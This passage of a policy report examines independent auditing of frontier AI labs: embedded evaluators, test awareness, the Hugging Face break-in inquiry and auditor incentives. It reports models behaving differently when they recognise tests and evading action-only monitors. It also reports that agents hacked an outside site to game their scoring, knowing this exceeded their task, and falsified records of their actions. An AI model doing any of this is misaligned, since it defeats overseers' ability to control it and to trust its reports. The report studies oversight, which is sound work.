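Measures of a different kind disagree even more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, when success is easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone inside the company complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person only two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.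 He may be right about the level of capability, but a limit on pace concerns the rate of change, and the OpenAI figures show rapid change too. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts at writing working code.

Frontier models are becoming harder to test. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular set of exam questions, contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93 per cent. Once several models reach that ceiling, the test can't show which is better or whether progress continues. METR avoids this by adding longer tasks, but their length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, a 27-hour task would become one of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Having people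 complete enough of those tasks for comparison would be slow and expensive.

Longer tasks would still not test judgement, which matters for choosing research directions and is harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that the need for human work still limits the pace of AI research in some areas. But METR's own researchers had to judge the answers, and an auditor couldn't easily repeat this every month at five companies.

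Auditors could also measure how a company works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August. In one week of July, safety work received 6 per cent of the computing power used for research. Auditors can check such numbers against internal records without testing a model. They would first have to agree with the company on what counts as "leading" a project or as safety work, because otherwise the company could improve its figures by relabelling. They should also prefer logs to staff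 opinions. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

Even good measurements may not settle whether a company has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that after METR's study, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have passed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. But the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

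A ban on all training may be the easiest limit to audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that one way to enforce a temporary pause could be to require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models. The auditor would then look for any training and would not have to judge how much progress it had produced, but would still have to show that the audit was complete.

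### Models that know they are being tested

Outside evaluators told NPR in September that their methods were far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from one model to a system of several agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

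More time wouldn't help if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators were losing the ability to see how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. In August the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the average effect was small, but models answered people who seemed to work at AI laboratories more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost a way of noticing the problem.

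The UK AI Security Institute reported a broader decline in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Kaplan also accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but he thinks companies can still detect specific kinds of misconduct if they also make their monitoring models more capable.

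ITHome lists the scores of four recent Claude models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The larger models may behave better, but they may also be better at recognising a test, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

As a remedy, Chiodo recommends observing models in ordinary use, when they have no reason to suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this reveals problems only after they have begun. Auditors probably need evidence from both tests and ordinary use. More reassuringly, Mallen told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat on a task, are not pursuing any goal that extends far beyond it. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, still considers evaluations some of the best available evidence about the safety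 of AI models.

### The charge of pseudoscience

According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump administration officials had also distrusted the leading evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Those ties are a reason to examine an evaluator's methods closely, but they don't show that the methods are wrong.

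The evaluators' own doubts partly support Sacks's charge. If a test can't predict how a model will behave outside the test, a confident claim that the model is safe or dangerous goes beyond the evidence.

But auditors can do much of their work without predicting a model's behaviour. They can check whether a company held the safety review that its policy requires, who can copy the model's weights, and how many alerts staff ignored last month. Auditors in other industries answer the same kind of questions about records and conduct. The accord that Trump signed asks outside auditors or evaluators to make a similar check of whether a company's internal controls are working.

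An auditor can also test an argument without testing a model. In May, METR concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, question wording and framing. Critics who want better science from the industry would presumably welcome such a review.

The reply has limits, because many safety policies depend on capability tests. If a policy requires stronger security once a model can help build a biological weapon, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and acted on the result. But if the test failed to detect that ability, the company would pass the audit with safeguards that were too weak. Sacks's objection therefore applies to the tests companies use for their own release decisions as well as to outsiders' tests. Without outside assessments,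 developers would still rely on the same science, and nobody would check how they used it.

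## Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic took the first step of Amodei's plan on 15 October, when it announced its arrangement for six embedded METR staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. According to the announcement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can make METR remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

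The company had wanted more control than that. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a large say in what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but an evaluator may need information that a company considers secret to judge a model's dangers.

METR, the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, can publish without the company's approval. Evaluators in the second tier can too, but they receive less access. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. A favourable review from an evaluator in the lowest tier is weaker evidence than one from a higher tier, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

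Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators see.

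### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a separate task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs.

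Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team ignored a month of alerts. If Apollo finds the alerts in the monitoring records, it can report them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know how serious the missing information was.

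| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone could detect it | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | Selected models, training and monitoring records, approved staff | Versions of the model from that run, with its training and monitoring records | Selected models, tests, results and approved staff | "Deep access" to models and systems |
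| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | No end date reported | Six weeks | No end date reported |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | Yes | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Yes, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
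| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Power to stop training or release | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. In its September principles for assessors, the company had already asked for time to fix findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, since attackers could use it before the company repairs it, but less sense for a finding that managers skipped a safety review, because publishing that finding does not add to the danger.

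### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google and Meta have let METR examine internal models, though on more restrictive terms than Anthropic now offers. In the exercise that covered four companies in February and March, each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR still concluded, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to begin small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals.

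Musk's xAI has given METR access to its models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Google, Meta and xAI are also due to hire auditors under the White House accord, but it does not require those auditors to work inside the companies. Microsoft did not sign the accord, and Nadella endorsed independent auditors without setting a deadline.

### The five minimum conditions

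Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for Transluce and METR. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's meets all five demands, though Anthropic's comes much closer.

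The first condition is independence. Evaluators must keep editorial control, and they must not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. METR meets this condition fairly well, since Anthropic can't veto its reports and METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the company down. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival has little reason to treat it as an audit.

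OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the second condition, which calls for several organisations with different expertise and views. Its four assessors will examine training, monitoring, alignment tests and the models' internals. Anthropic has given only METR full access, and its other evaluators are at an early stage. The letter's signers also want evaluators to explain where they disagree, which they cannot do if only one team has seen the evidence.

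Both companies meet part of the third condition, transparency. METR can describe Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's narrow categories for redaction are close to this. OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce also can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to examine. The signers also want evaluators to speak to a company's board without anyone filtering what they say. The White House accord calls for reports to a board committee, which could satisfy this if the evaluators write the reports themselves.

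The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, covers both lawsuits and loss of funding. METR refuses payment, which reduces the funding risk. Published accounts of the agreements describe no promise by either company not to sue over an unflattering conclusion. Employees who talk to evaluators may also need protection, which the letter does not demand. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

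The fifth condition is that evaluators have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, and OpenAI falls short of it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessors can't read its internal Slack messages and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet, and that it expects to deepen them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found an admission in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

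Transluce acknowledges that its pilot doesn't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised, and by 4 December Apollo was also complaining of limited access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite result.

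Anthropic's exclusions are smaller but still broader than the letter allows, since it exempts only data belonging to customers and other third parties. Withholding the architecture matters if a safety argument depends on it, such as an argument based on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, and two months later his organisation accepted terms below its minimum. That was probably sensible, because an evaluator learns more from six weeks of limited access than from none. But it also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have while companies can turn them away.

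### Resident examiners without a regulator

Like Amodei, Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The comparison describes the daily job well. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so examiners work inside the bank and try to notice trouble before it reaches the public.

METR has less authority than a bank examiner. Examiners act for a public agency. In the United States they can demand a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR works under a contract with the company it examines, so if Anthropic refused to hand over a document, METR could complain publicly but couldn't compel Anthropic to produce it. If METR thought a training run was dangerous, it could publish that opinion but couldn't stop the run. Anthropic could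 also let the arrangement lapse, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors over findings it dislikes.

The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He suggests watching whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable.

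A banking agency can also compare the banks it supervises. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but an information barrier limits what the six people on its Anthropic team can tell their colleagues. The barrier protects trade secrets, but if the two companies agreed on a common limit, someone would need to see both companies' records.

METR can publish its reports, whereas American bank supervisors generally keep their examination reports confidential. Rival developers deciding whether to hold back would find a public report more useful than a secret one, even if the evaluator has no power to enforce it.

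### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders had carried out a shorter investigation inside a company before any of these agreements. The hacking test that led to July's Hugging Face break-in involved tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The results appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

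The three first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they had questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

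To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a good test for missing records, although OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automatic scoring system into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test of its public products would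 have missed most of them.

The investigators could not say how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the agreed scope excluded these questions. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after the period under study. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did that week than about whether it could happen again.

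The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry needs: complete records, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. The August team had the interviews and most of the records. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers, and it did not investigate the training.

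Even where the investigators had good access, there was too much evidence for them to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had contained only one million, three people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 11 years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work and could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the cases the team found were small and obvious.

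OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the team's private report had used more than 100. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. A regulator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about this, because it would not depend on invitations.

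### What the evaluators have changed

The clearest changes to come from outside evaluations so far are repairs to safeguards. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August, and they found several flaws that could have let agents escape oversight. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the patches. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. In March, a METR employee ran a similar three-week test at Anthropic and also found new vulnerabilities.

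METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, as well as its finding that the company's development had roughly doubled in speed. Apollo has not yet published its two reports on OpenAI.

There is no good evidence that an evaluator's finding has made a company slow down. OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development by late August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The break-in is enough to explain that slowdown. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus on 26 October, before METR published its finding about the company's speed. METR's staff had been inside the company since August and may have shared early results, but Anthropic has not cited those results as a reason for the delay.

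Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned in September 2026 that evaluators might achieve little if their findings did not influence decisions about development. OpenAI and Transluce hope to work together again for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

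## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI will have a say in whether Transluce returns in 2027. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody at the company complains about a finding. The White House accord doesn't specify who picks the auditors, so each company is left to hire its own.

### How an auditor comes to please its client

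An auditor can drift towards the answer its client wants without anyone offering a bribe:

1. Selection: the company talks to several auditors and chooses the one with the narrowest plan or the gentlest reputation. Strict auditors win fewer contracts.
2. Fees: auditors compete on price, and the easiest way to cut costs is to skip difficult tests. The company may also buy consulting from the same firm, which then has more income to lose.
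3. Renewal: by the second year the auditor has staff who know this client and a budget that depends on it. A harsh report now puts a steady income at risk.
4. Later employment: individual auditors know that the company pays well and may one day hire them.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that repeat contracts and later jobs can each weaken scrutiny, even without outright fraud.

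Some invented figures show how much renewal can matter. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from each client, and each client has a 90 per cent chance of renewing every year. The auditor can expect nine more years of profit from a client. If a critical report cuts this year's chance of renewal to 50 per cent, the auditor can expect only five more years, a loss of $800,000 in expected profit.

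An oversight body could recheck one report in five and bar any auditor found to have hidden a serious problem. An auditor with one client would then lose $1.8 million in future profit if caught. Since the chance of being caught is one in five, the expected loss is only $360,000, and hiding the problem is still more profitable than reporting it. With three clients, the expected loss rises to $1.08 million, which makes reporting more profitable.

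An auditor that depends on one client is hard to discipline. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees raises doubts about independence, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent, but only five AI developers signed the accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI may have to be higher.

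Refusing payment, as METR does, removes the fee from this calculation but not the wish to be invited back.

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell their clients. But companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not.

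### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. Yet plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

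The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
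4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for airborne dust were especially suspicious. They reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it, but when engineers measured dust at the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit.

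The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them. This is strong evidence that the terms of the job caused the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' checks.

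Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a rule, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The regulator also had auditors' work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

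AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and part of the remedy applies there too. A second team could recount the alerts that staff ignored in a randomly chosen month, or rerun a fifth of the tests behind a report. The improvement would probably be smaller, because there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results.

A dust level has a true value that a second team can measure with the same kind of instrument, but two competent AI evaluators may get different results from one model because they prompt it differently. In AI audits, a bonus for agreeing with a second team might therefore teach auditors to guess what that team would report.

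Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. There are far fewer AI evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign biologists to inspect a company's computing records.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Plants presumably cleaned up because accurate reports would reach an agency that acted on them. No regulator has a similar duty to act on METR's reports, so making audits of AI companies more honest might change the companies' conduct much less.

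### Designs for AI

The proposals for AI differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice now | The audited company | The company, charities or both | Nobody with formal authority |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers, in proportion to their AI spending, with some charitable money | The fund |
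| Random or official assignment | A lottery or an official | A central fund, as in Gujarat | A second team that repeats some of the work |
| Accreditation | The company, from an approved list | Not settled | An oversight body that can withdraw accreditation |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body runs the tests itself | Developers | The federal government |
| Musk's peer review | Nobody, since rivals do the testing | Presumably the rivals | Nobody, with government as a last resort |

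Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund into which each leading developer would pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million, and even the lower amount should cover a continuous AAL-3 audit. The fund would also rotate auditors after a set period, though Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors shows that rotation alone doesn't keep them honest.

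The largest contributors could capture the fund by threatening to stop paying. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes guarding against this with agreements that tie several years of funding to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access. Once every developer pays, a company saves nothing by refusing an audit, which makes volunteering easier. But the fund can't help a developer that acts alone, because a sole contributor is still paying for its own auditor through an intermediary.

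Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. This makes sense for ordinary failures of AI products. But an insurer's losses are limited to what its policies cover, so it has less reason to pay auditors to look for catastrophic risks that those policies exclude.

A first mover's audit is more convincing if someone else assigns the auditor, because rivals can't say that the company picked a friend. But the company then has to let in people it didn't choose. Whoever keeps the list of eligible auditors could also capture the process. If officials keep it, they may choose auditors for political reasons. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic.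 His replacement resigned after about three months.

Accreditation lets the company choose its auditor but rules out the worst ones. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, to set standards, repeat some audits and withdraw credentials from auditors that fail. To limit capture, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would reserve a significant share of seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Companies might delay audits until they see which auditors the body approves, but it could avoid this by promising to recognise earlier audits that meet its standard.

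### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis modeled his proposed AI oversight body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, who fund it, under the SEC's supervision. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the new body's board. But companies would supply most of the computing equipment and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE, so the board might depend on them to interpret the test results.

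FINRA's enforcement record is a warning. Kahn cites a consulting firm's study of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", which found that at least 13 firms deserved the label and FINRA had applied it to none. A former FINRA head of enforcement has also said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Nguyen and colleagues note that public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, yet people still worry that the public members' interests shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but would not use industry money to define what counts as safe.

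Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power from the day it opened to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would be harder for companies to capture through funding, but easier for an administration to influence.

Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have his proposed watchdog running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The administration considered a version under the SEC. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight but then began planning their own standards body (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

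The plan included a system for certifying independent auditors, according to a Chinese news report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Three developers would thus set up the organisation that decides who is qualified to audit them. Without a federal supervisor, it would lack FINRA's main protection against capture. Some people in the industry fear it would shut out competitors, especially open-source developers, according to the same report. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has a similar worry about joint safety work. He is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

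In a joint body, no member has to go first, because all of them submit to the same tests. But it also gives a reluctant company a respectable reason to put off outside scrutiny until the body launches, which was planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Musk's peer review

Under Musk's plan, rival labs would test each other's models, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" as participants (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

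Peer review by rival developers would bring in people who already know how to test frontier models. Reviewers might be tempted to exaggerate a rival's faults. A less obvious risk is that two companies that review each other repeatedly can trade leniency. If company A delays company B's model, B can later delay A's, so both may decide to go easy on each other. Publishing the reviews and assigning reviewers at random would help.

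A company that opened its models to rivals first would give them an early look and get nothing back. Companies can solve this by exchanging access at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did for safety tests in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But access to the model alone wouldn't let a rival check whether the company followed its safety policy. That would require records that no company would show a competitor.

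### Too few auditors

All of these designs except peer review need more auditors than there are. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff.

Embedded teams would quickly use up the supply of these people. If each of the five developers in the accord admitted three teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the teams would need 90 people, not counting anyone who rechecked their work.

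Many qualified people also have ties to the companies. Former employees may hold shares they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. The field is small enough that the candidates for science adviser at the companies' planned standards body included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

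The ties to effective altruism that worry Trump's officials could bias an evaluator the other way, toward exaggerating danger. A nonprofit funded by people who want AI to slow down doesn't need a developer's goodwill, but it may hesitate to publish a reassuring report. Evaluators should disclose such funding, as they should disclose shares. Having a second team recheck the work helps counter both biases, because it can expose exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies or the movement would leave very few people to do the work.

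If a law required deep audits of every developer tomorrow, many of those audits would probably be shallow. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what the evaluators found.

The usual reply is that demand for audits will produce auditors, since few people will train for a profession without clients. Some evidence supports this. The British Standards Institution, a long-established certifier, launched three AI assessment schemes in October, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One prepares companies for checks that European law will require for some biometric systems from December 2027. In November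 a new firm, AURÄI, launched in Lagos with AI agents that collect evidence and test controls under human supervision. Its founder cited the White House accord as a sign of growing demand, according to Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026).

These firms mostly check how businesses use AI, which is very different from inspecting a frontier training run. Academic researchers are a more promising source, because many already have the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest training and accrediting them to do audits for extra income, and also want some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. A lawsuit over a critical report could cost an auditor far more than the fee, and that risk could deter auditors from taking on the riskiest systems.

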